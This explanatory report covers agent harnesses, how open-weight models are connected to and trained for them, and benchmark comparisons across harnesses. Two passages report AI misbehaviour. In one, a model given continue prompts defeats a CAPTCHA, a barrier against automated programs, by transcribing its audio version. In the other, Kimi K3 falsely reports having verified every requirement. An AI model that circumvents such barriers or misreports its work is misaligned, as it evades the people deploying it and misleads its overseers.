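# The Spread of AI Agent Harnesses to Open-Weight Models and Low-Resource Users

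## Agent harnesses, open-weight models and what spreads between them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using software tools and reading the result of each step before taking the next. A language model cannot do this alone because it takes in text, produces text and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. The software around the model supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests, keeps a record of the work so far and ends the run. Engineers call this software an agent harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common shorthand "agent = model + harness". Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its Claude models, and Codex, which OpenAI builds for its GPT models, are harnesses.

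Many harnesses and some strong models are free to download. A small group can run one of these models in a harness and get a kind of agent that, until recently, only large laboratories offered. How good that agent is depends on which parts of the laboratories' agents carry over to it.

There is no settled definition of a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposed a test with four conditions. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model tools that can read and change something outside the model, and it must manage what enters and leaves the model's view. It must also contain at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. That control condition is the debatable one. PI, a deliberately bare harness, sets no limit on the number of steps and no default time limit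 on commands, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, treat it as a harness like any other. (Benchmark makers also use "harness" for the program that grades a model's finished work, which is something else.)

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users send it requests. Licences for open weights vary. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the permissive MIT licence. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model and have more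 than $20 million in revenue, which doesn't affect hobbyists.

Size limits who can run an open-weight model more than the licence does. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that these models range from under one billion to nearly three trillion parameters. The largest are far too big for a home computer, so running an open-weight model often means renting it from a hosting company. Many developers do this. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic through one such service, Vercel's AI Gateway, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover only one company's customers, but the upward trend is clear.

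A low-resource actor is a person or group without the money, staff or computing power to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). Hobbyists, university groups, small firms and small criminal groups all qualify.

### One repair, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI described how Codex runs a model. The run described below is invented, but it follows Bolin's mechanics and uses a real bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the user database even when nobody had supplied a username. The official fix, printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), adds two lines that make the function return at once if the username or the password is missing.

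The user types a request to fix the bug, and Codex places it at the end of a much longer input. This input begins with general instructions and a list of tools, with their names and the arguments they accept. Codex then adds a note on permissions, including which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, followed by any standing instructions the user keeps on file and the current folder. The model receives all of this as tokens, which are units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

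The model's reply is a tool call, a structured request that the harness can carry out. This one names the shell tool, which runs commands, and gives a command that prints the file with the login function. So far the model has only produced text. Codex then runs the command, adds the request and the file's contents to the end of the earlier input, and sends it all back to the model.

Suppose the model next requests an edit that puts the two new lines at the very top of the function, where GPT-5.2 put them when OpenAI had it recall the repair from memory. That is the wrong place because on some sites people sign in with a different identifier, such as an email address, which the function looks up in its first two lines. A check above the lookup stops those people from signing in. Codex makes the edit anyway. The model then requests a run of the project's tests, and if one of them covers sign-in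 by email, it fails. Codex returns the error text to the model, as it did with the file. The model requests a second edit that moves the check below the lookup, then requests another test run, and the tests pass.

The model then sends the user an ordinary message with no tool call, so Codex ends the run and hands control back. This basic loop does not verify that the repair is correct. Some harnesses prompt the model to recheck its work at this point.

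Because the model has no memory, every request has to include the whole history. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the harness sends about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over the run. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens produce a history of 100,000 tokens, but the harness sends about five million in total. Providers reduce the computation by reusing earlier work when a new request begins exactly as the last one did, so harness authors try not to change the beginning. Bolin mentions an early Codex bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order and prevented this reuse.

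A model also has a hard limit on how many tokens it can take into account in one call, including its own output. This limit is called the context window, and a long run can fill it. Codex tracks the token count and, past a threshold, replaces the history with a much shorter version, which engineers call compaction. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, runs the same check after every tool result. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, the harness cut 1,450 messages (about 834,000 tokens) to three (about 7,800 tokens) and still kept the location of the work, the scores so far, the approaches already rejected and the point to resume from.

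### Early history

The agent loop predates the products built on it. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, reading each result before continuing. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, put GPT-4 in such a loop and let it set its own sub-tasks to reach a user's goal. The program drew enormous attention but was notorious for repeating steps without making progress. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-agent, which gave the model commands for viewing, searching and editing code that suited it better than the ones programmers use. These systems are old by the standards of late 2026, but mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent, still appears on current leaderboards.

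### Two benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and similar issues from open-source Python projects, including the Django bug. An agent solves an issue if its change to the code passes tests it never sees. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard problems it audited and signs that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the answers in training. These findings are a good reason to distrust a high score, but they matter less when comparing two harnesses that run the same model, since any answers it memorized are available in both.

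Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task has its own prepared environment and tests, and scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 80 tasks in the first version (May 2025), 89 in version 2.0, 74 in version 3.0 and 66 in version 4.0 (August 2026). For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired others and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5 scores 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, a rise that probably comes mostly from changes to the test.

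### Four things that can spread

When an agent "spreads", at least four things may be spreading: the harness code, the knowledge of how to build a harness, the model weights, and the habits a model learned in training for working in a particular harness. These have different owners and spread by different routes.

Code is the most visible thing that spreads. The source of Codex is public, and users can change the address of the model it contacts, so it works with any server that offers the same interface. Closed harnesses can also run open-weight models. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Code is distributed as a closed program. Still, the Snorkel AI leaderboard lists it running GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 solves 41.8% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code, compared with 44.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same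 harness.

Knowledge of how to build a harness can spread without any code. A competent programmer could write a working loop from Bolin's article, including its advice about keeping the start of the input stable, without copying a line of Codex. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts the harness's policy (when to validate, how to recover from a failure, when to stop) in readable text, separate from the program that executes it, so people can copy the know-how by copying a document. Li and colleagues, a university group in Singapore, built their own coding agent because openJiuwen, an agent framework, had no ready-made one for their tests. They assembled it from the framework's public parts and gave it seven tools. With a GPT model, it outscored Codex on two of three benchmarks, though narrowly and on a single run of each task. The group made the design choices but relied on the framework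 for much of the code, so both knowledge and code spread in this case.

Model weights are distributed as files, without a harness. On its own, a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 answers one prompt and stops, but its owner can choose any harness to run it in. Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in four harnesses, most of which came from organisations other than the model's developer.

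Habits are the least obvious of the four. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning inside a harness. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The model gains general skill, but it also learns that harness's tool names and its methods for editing files and submitting finished work. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, before and after brief training in each.

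| Harness | Before training | After training in that harness |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi (independent) | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The same weights solve nine times as many problems in Alibaba's own harness as in OpenAI's Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the Codex result to unfamiliar tools and an unfamiliar way of submitting a repair. The model gained 22.6 points after one pass over 293 training tasks, which fits that explanation, since a model that could not fix bugs at all would probably not have improved so quickly. The result in Pi, a harness Alibaba did not make, complicates the explanation. Before this training, the model does almost as well in Pi as in Alibaba's harness, perhaps because Pi offers only four simple tools and leaves little to get wrong.

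Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, isolated the same effect in a text game about household chores. They trained models with 13 commands, such as "Go" with a drawer as its argument, then merged the commands into five with new names while keeping the chores the same. Going to a drawer, for example, became one option of a "ReceptacleControl" command. Models trained in a harness with minimal tool descriptions did well before the change, but their performance dropped sharply after it, while models trained with richer guidance about the tools coped much better.

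So an open-weight model can lack the habits that work well in a given harness. Outsiders can train the model to have them, even for a closed harness, because the training method of Xu and colleagues needs only the traffic between harness and model. *LEGO-RL* (2026), from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained a larger Qwen model this way and raised its SWE-bench Verified score in Claude Code from 62.4% to 68.2%.

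It is less clear that training on several harnesses teaches a model a general skill that carries over to new ones. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on runs from four harnesses. They found average gains of under one percentage point in those four and no significant gain in a fifth that the model had not been trained on. The model initially solved only about 6% of problems, which left it few successes to learn from, so the result may be weak evidence about stronger models. Moonshot AI varied the harness while training Kimi K3, presumably to teach it this general skill.

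A model's habits can also spread through data, without its weights. Xu and colleagues ran a much larger Qwen model in Pi on 1,638 programming tasks, kept the 504 runs whose repairs passed every test, and published them under a licence that lets anyone train on them. Each run is a full record of the model's requests and the results, with 104 messages on average. Producing the collection took about 64 GPU-hours, or eight hours on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

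## How an open-weight model is connected to a published harness

Many harnesses, like Codex, let the user change the address at which they contact the model. Users can usually get an open-weight model to respond this way quickly, but getting good work out of it can be much harder, because the model may use the tools badly or write tool calls that the harness cannot read.

### Pointing a harness at another model

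Sebastian Raschka's tutorial *Using Local Coding Agents* (2026) connects Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to three harnesses. Raschka first loads the model into Ollama, an inference server program that holds the weights, accepts requests at an address on the user's computer and returns the model's replies. Ollama accepts requests in the format that OpenAI created for its own service and most open tools have since adopted. In Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, Raschka chooses "Custom Provider" and enters the address and the model's name. Codex needs a short settings file that names the model and sets Ollama as the provider.

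Claude Code has no equivalent setting, and it sends its requests in Anthropic's format, so another program has to imitate Anthropic's server. Ollama can do this with a single command. Xu and colleagues, at Nvidia, built a more general version for Polar, their training system. Their proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the inference server, identifies four request formats (one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI) by the request's path and headers. It converts the messages, tool definitions and stopping rules to the common OpenAI format, forwards the request, and converts the reply back to the harness's format. If the harness requests a streamed reply, the proxy waits for the whole reply and then sends it in pieces. The harness needs no changes. Hosted routers such as OpenRouter provide a similar service, giving access to many companies' models through one address.

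Translation doesn't remove every obstacle. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) put a proxy of this kind between Claude Code and several open-weight models. Requests to two of the models failed at first because Claude Code's fixed context limit conflicted with the context length used in their training. The researchers had to rescale the models' context length before testing them. When DeepSeek tested its V4.1-Flash model in Codex, it adapted the tool definitions.

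### From messages to tokens and back

The inference server receives a list of messages and tool definitions, but the model reads a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short script that developers usually publish with the weights, converts the list into that sequence. It adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it, and it puts the tool definitions in the format used during training. Template errors are easy to miss because the model often still answers, but less well.

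A parser does the reverse for the model's output. It searches the text for the pattern that marks a tool call and extracts the tool's name and arguments. Model families use different patterns, so both the parser and the template must match the model.

The household game that Kim and colleagues used shows what can go wrong. After they merged and renamed the game's commands, the correct call for walking to a countertop was:

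`ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`

A Qwen model that had trained with the old commands wrote this instead:

`GoTo("countertop 1")`

The harness carries out the first call and returns the result. A person can see what the second call is for, but there is no tool called GoTo and the argument lacks a name, so the harness returns "Invalid tool format" and the agent wastes a step.

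Models that had trained with one-line tool descriptions got this error on 81.2% of their attempts after the change, although a model can in principle read the error and try again. Models that had trained with fuller descriptions and more information at each step wrote valid calls 95.7% of the time. But in about a third of those valid calls, they asked for something that was impossible at that moment, and the success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

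The failure is worse when the parser finds no call at all. The harness then has only an ordinary message, which ends the run in a loop like Codex's. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model trained on coding runs from OpenHands, a widely used open harness. It solves 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, another open harness. Thangarajah and colleagues found that OpenCode's parser could not read the model's calls, and most of its runs there contained no readable action. The general-purpose Qwen model that SWE-Lego was built on scores 18.4% in OpenCode, so the extra training more than halved the score there.

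Format errors seem to be uncommon when the tools are plain and the models are less narrowly trained. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gave 14 models the same tool definitions without adjusting them for any model, and its harness rejected only 3.3% of their calls. Smaller models still make such errors. In one of Raschka's tests, North Mini Code, a Cohere model that fits on a good home computer, produced extra data after a complete tool call, and the test program rejected the whole reply.

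### Tools from separate programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a harness use tools from separate programs, such as one that searches a company's database. The harness requests each tool's name, description and accepted arguments from the program that provides it, and adds these to the tool definitions it sends to the model. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness passes the call to the program and returns the result to the model as usual.

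A developer can write a tool once and use it in any harness that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whichever model is running. According to *The Agent Harness Field Guide*, Codex can use MCP both to call other programs' tools and to let other programs call it as a tool. However, every extra tool definition takes up space in the model's input.

### The main open harnesses

Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, distinguishes harnesses built mainly for coding, such as Pi and OpenCode, from Hermes and OpenClaw, which add a personal-assistant layer with chat connections, personal memory and scheduled tasks. The table compares these four with five others. (A "skill" in the table is a set of written instructions for one kind of task.)

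| Harness | Language | Tools and design | Ways to extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Python | Shell, file editor and browser, in a sandbox | Python toolkit, MCP |
| OpenCode | TypeScript | Shell, file tools, delegation to subagents; one server for several interfaces | Plugins, MCP |
| Pi | TypeScript | Four tools: read, write, edit, shell | Extensions |
| Goose | Rust | Takes most of its tools from MCP programs | MCP |
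| Qwen Code | TypeScript | Shell and file tools; generally asks before writing | Extensions, MCP |
| Codex CLI | Rust | Shell and file editing, in a sandbox | MCP in both directions |
| Hermes | Python | Coding tools plus assistant features | Skills, which it feeds back into its memory |
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | Coding tools plus over 30 chat channels | Plugins, skills |
| DeepSeek Harness | TypeScript | From one shell tool to 26 tools, depending on the mode | Replaceable plugins, MCP |

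Harnesses vary enormously in size, though their core is tiny. A programmer who blogs as emrebener puts the basic loop at about thirty lines of Python, and TinyAgent, a teaching harness that Grootendorst co-wrote, has about 600. Pi and OpenCode are moderately large, and OpenClaw is much larger. The extra code adds features but may add little to coding ability. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, which has roughly 100 lines, and 77.6% in OpenHands.

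Harnesses also differ in how much text they send before any work begins. Snehal Patel, a blogger, cites a test with a trivial programming task in which the harness's own overhead was about 2,600 tokens per request in Pi, 15,000 in Codex and 27,000 in Claude Code. These figures are second-hand, and the one for Claude Code may be too high for some setups, since Raschka logged a Claude Code run that used 578,000 input tokens over 25 turns, or about 23,000 per turn with the growing history included. Still, overhead this large is a problem for models with short context windows. SERA-32B, one of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested, was trained on at most 32,768 tokens at a time, so 27,000 tokens of overhead would leave it less than 6,000 for the task.

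DeepSeek Harness is the newest of the nine and has the most unusual design. DeepSeek released the code on 13 August 2026 under the MIT licence, and noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) describes its structure. Most harnesses have a fixed loop to which users add tools. In DeepSeek Harness, the loop is one line in a configuration file that lists 56 components, and outsiders can add their own code at 26 of them. In Minimal mode the model has little more than a shell. Standard mode starts with 26 tools, including web search. In a third mode the model writes short TypeScript programs that call the tools, so one reply can make tool calls that would otherwise take several rounds.

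Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* reports that, by DeepSeek's own count, the harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins in early November. DeepSeek used the harness's Minimal mode for most of its published coding scores for V4.1-Flash, so outsiders can download both the model and the harness behind those scores, which users of closed models cannot do.

### Training the model to suit the harness

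If a model runs in a harness but performs badly, its owner can train the model instead of changing the harness. Polar does this with the same proxy that translates requests. The model attempts a coding task in an unmodified harness while the proxy records every request, the exact tokens of every reply, and the probability the model gave to each token. Reinforcement learning then rewards the runs whose repairs pass the tests. The proxy records exact tokens because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a trainer that split it again might reward tokens the model never produced.

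One coding problem can involve hundreds of requests, and training on each as a separate example is slow. Polar joins two requests into a single example when the later request begins with everything in the earlier one. In a comparison over three training steps, this cut the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

As the previous section's table shows, one small Qwen model gained 22.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified from training in Codex but only 0.6 from training in Alibaba's own Qwen Code. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the model solved 113 more after training in Codex and three more after training in Qwen Code, and a gain of three could easily be chance. The training records of Xu and colleagues support their explanation that Codex's tools were unfamiliar. During the first ten training steps, the model succeeded on 9.5% of attempts in Codex and 61.6% in Qwen Code. During the last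 ten, it succeeded on 54.5% and 66.0%. The model seems to have spent much of its training in Codex learning to use the harness, which it didn't need to do in Qwen Code.

The Claude Code results fit this account less well. Success on the training tasks rose from 28.8% to 67.0%, but the benchmark score rose by only 4.8 points. Much of what the model learned therefore did not carry over to the benchmark. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training.

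Kim and colleagues tested whether a model needs a good harness during training or can be given one later. They trained some models in a bare harness and gave them a more informative one only for the test, while others trained with the informative harness from the start. Under one common training method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 22.5 points higher when it had the informative harness from the start. For a smaller model, late adaptation recovered more than half of the gap with a fifth of the original training budget. I expect the size of the effect to differ elsewhere, because these were small models in a simple game and the informative harness listed the valid tools at every step. The game's simulator can compute that list, but it is usually unavailable in a real software project.

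Training in a richer harness can also backfire if the model later runs in a plainer one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that were trained on runs with specialised tools and then kept calling those tools in a harness that lacked them, until they ran out of turns. On a chemistry task, this training left the success rate unchanged at 12%.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training in a single harness causes most of the trouble that open-weight coding models have in other harnesses. They point out that untrained models' scores vary less between harnesses, which is true in percentage points, but those scores are low to begin with. The base Qwen3-32B model falls from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional drop than for any of the four trained models between the same two harnesses. Training can make a model dependent on one parser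 or set of commands, as it did with SWE-Lego, but some of the variation exists before that training.

The obvious remedy is to train in several harnesses, but the evidence for it is mixed. Le and colleagues found almost no benefit for a model that could solve few problems at the start. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They made three versions of each of five harness parts (the instructions, tool definitions, tool output, context management and workflow), which can be combined into 243 harnesses. They chose 18 of these so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appears equally often. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained across the 18 averaged 41.2% on three benchmarks in Claude Code, which it had never used, compared with 35.4% after training in one harness. On the one benchmark where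 they checked, it lost only 0.2 points in the original harness. Training on all 243 harnesses with the same budget worked less well than training on the 18.

Training a model in the target harness probably helps more than training it in a variety of harnesses. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a Qwen model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw gained 4.6 points in Codex. When the training also included Codex and OpenClaw, the gain in Codex was 20.3 points.

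Developers of large open-weight models now do this themselves. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, and in OpenCode, Pi and three modes of DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek then merged models from different runs to combine what they had learned. It tested the result in eight harness configurations, and scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities do not depend on one harness, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because most of those harnesses had been part of the model's training. Codex, which the report does not name among the training harnesses, came last on one of the two benchmarks and within 0.1 points of last on the other. The model still worked as an agent in Codex, with a score of 65.6%, unlike the small Qwen model, which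 scored 3.8%.

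## Whether a harness that works with one model works with another

A harness that has done well with Claude or GPT may not do as well with an open-weight model. A harness is portable if many different models do better with it than with some other harness. It fits a model if it helps that model more than it helps others.

Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the success rate of model *m* in harness *h*. Moving the model from harness B to harness A changes its score by

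*g*(*m*) = *S*(*m*, A) − *S*(*m*, B).

If *g* is positive for nearly every model, A is more portable than B. If *g* is larger for Kimi than for GLM, A fits Kimi better. Both can be true, as when *g* is ten points for Kimi and four for GLM. But if *g* is positive for one model and negative for another, which harness is better depends on the model. An agent's score also usually varies between runs, so a difference shows portability or fit only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model and harness.

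*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two indices of how well a harness works with different models. The first, Fit, is for a single model. For each benchmark, the paper takes the model's average score with the harness, counting attempts that don't end normally as zero, and divides it by the same figure for that model's best harness. Fit is the average of these ratios across benchmarks, expressed out of 100. The second index, Cross-Model Fit, is the geometric mean of a harness's Fit values across models, so one bad pairing lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. In the paper's tests with open-weight models, OpenCode had the highest Cross-Model Fit of four harnesses, but the best harness still varied between models and benchmarks.

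### Sixty-six pairings

Li and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, for a total of 22 pairings. They tested each pairing on three benchmarks, which gives 66 results. TUA-Bench has 120 tasks of general terminal use, and ALE-CLI has 99 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam. They used only the 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks that don't need a data-centre GPU. Scores are percentages and include partial credit on the first two benchmarks. The best score in each row is in bold.

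| Benchmark and model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench: Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | **68.9** |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | **66.4** | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | **63.0** | – |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | **64.4** | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | **62.6** | – |
| ALE-CLI: Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | **54.3** |
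| GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | **58.5** | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | **51.7** | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | **54.9** | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | **51.2** | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: Claude Opus 5 | **57.1** | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | **60.3** | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | **42.9** | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | **28.6** | – |
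| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | **9.5** | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

On Terminal-Bench, the ranking of the two closed models depends on the harness. Claude solves more tasks than GPT in OpenHands (36 to 31) but fewer in Pi (19 to 38). Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowers Claude's score by 27 percentage points and raises GPT's by 11. A team that compared the models only in OpenHands would therefore pick the weaker one for Pi.

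Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of the differences in the table must be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged pairings to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, about 13% of the outcomes typically changed between two identical runs. If Terminal-Bench varies as much, a rerun would change about eight of the 63 outcomes, some in each direction, and the total would typically move by about three tasks, or 4.5 points. The reversal between Claude and GPT is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solve only one more task with their best harness than with the next best. Li and colleagues stress that the best harness changes from one benchmark to another for four of the five models, but for GLM and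 DeepSeek this may be partly due to chance.

Kimi K3 is the only model that does best with the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks. It leads its next-best harness by 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points. Compared with that next-best harness, openJiuwen scores higher on 55 tasks, lower on 27 and the same on 200, a split that would rarely arise by chance. The lead varies by field on ALE-CLI, where it is 25 points in the life sciences, but Kimi K3 does slightly better with Pi in computing and mathematics.

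Some of this lead may come from how the study was run. On two of the benchmarks, Li and colleagues had their self-assembled openJiuwen agent report the remaining time before every model call. In Pi, errors in the provider's data stream cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs, and these count as failures.

The best open-weight pairing trails the best closed one on every benchmark, but by very different amounts:

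| Benchmark | Best open-weight pairing | Best closed pairing | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, 64.4% | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 68.9% | 4.5 |
| ALE-CLI | Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, 54.9% | GPT-6 Astra in Pi, 58.5% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GLM-5.3 in DeepSeek Harness, 42.9% | GPT-6 Astra in Pi, 60.3% | 17.5 |

The first two gaps are small enough that a rerun might change them noticeably. They are also small only with the right harness. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 trails by 18 points on TUA-Bench and 19 on ALE-CLI. On Terminal-Bench, no choice of harness closes the gap. Kimi, the best open-weight model on the other two benchmarks, solves fewer tasks there than GLM does in any harness.

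### What happens after an error

Li and colleagues read agent logs to find out why the same model does well in one harness and badly in another. They took ten Terminal-Bench comparisons in which one model attempted one task in both OpenHands and Pi, and they coded 192 points where something had gone wrong and the agent could respond. In 180 of these, the model began the response without a prompt from the harness. It usually diagnosed or patched the fault, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The models could therefore mostly repair the errors they saw, and this ability mattered less than whether the harness returned the error in a form the model could use.

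Kimi K3 often sends a file edit without the new content. OpenHands has a stuck detector that ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 Kimi runs this way, 17% of all Kimi's runs in OpenHands. In one of them, Kimi had finished designing a repair to a payments program, then sent the same malformed edit four times, and the run ended with no code written. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. If the 48 runs had scored as well as Kimi's average run in openJiuwen, the gap between its scores in the two harnesses would have shrunk by more than half.

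The other case involves a command that never returned. The task was to move a text box in an image, and Kimi wrote a script for GIMP, an image editor, without the line that makes GIMP quit. Pi's shell tool has no default time limit and Kimi did not set one, so the command hung until the task's 40 minutes ran out, and the agent left no output file. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing line, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and finished in 11 minutes.

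Pi has no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs on two benchmarks ended with a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limit on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, so the lack of a default affects it less. This helps explain why a harness as minimal as Pi can be the best one for GPT and a poor one for Kimi.

Replies that reach the maximum output length cause similar trouble. Pi ends the run when this happens. openJiuwen asks the model to continue. It did so in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, like Pi, does not continue a reply that reaches the limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. On the larger of their two sets of SWE-bench problems, this model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. With a higher output limit, successes on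 the affected problems rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but could still be chance (*p* = 0.076).

Harness authors could fix most of these problems with a few lines of code, so a poor fit may be easy to repair once somebody has read the logs. Some failures are harder to fix by changing the harness. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it wrote in its final report that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck its work before finishing, but Kimi often repeated a check of its own that was wrong. In a task to design a game console chip, it compared two different frames of video, found no difference and reported a perfect match, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

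A harness's prompts can also change whether a model stops to ask for human help. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to solve it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. openJiuwen twice sent its standard message telling the model to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. The openJiuwen run got full marks and the other two got zero, although many people deploying an agent would prefer it to stop and ask.

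Small open-weight models can fail at an even earlier stage, before they have done any work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, gave four of them the same 413 software issues in five harnesses. The table shows how many each solved. (Zarzycki ran the Gemma row and the DeepSeek Harness column separately, under somewhat different conditions.)

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek Harness |
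|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

Nemotron, an Nvidia model, solves six times as many issues in mini-SWE-agent as in Codex. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, mini-SWE-agent is almost useless and Codex is the best of the five harnesses. The causes are mostly mundane. mini-SWE-agent looks for a shell command in the visible text of the reply, and gpt-oss sometimes produces reasoning with no visible reply. In Codex, Zarzycki recorded an action by Nemotron on only 155 of 412 issues. Some of Nemotron's replies contained no tool call, and Codex rejected other requests.

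Habits from training probably affect how well a model works with a harness. In this set-up, Codex's instructions mentioned an editing tool, apply_patch, that was missing from the list of available tools. After Codex rejected the first call to it, Qwen called the tool again in 7.7% of runs and gpt-oss in 91.5%. OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and Codex, so gpt-oss presumably learned to rely on apply_patch in training. In most runs, gpt-oss eventually edited a file some other way.

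### Developers' own harnesses

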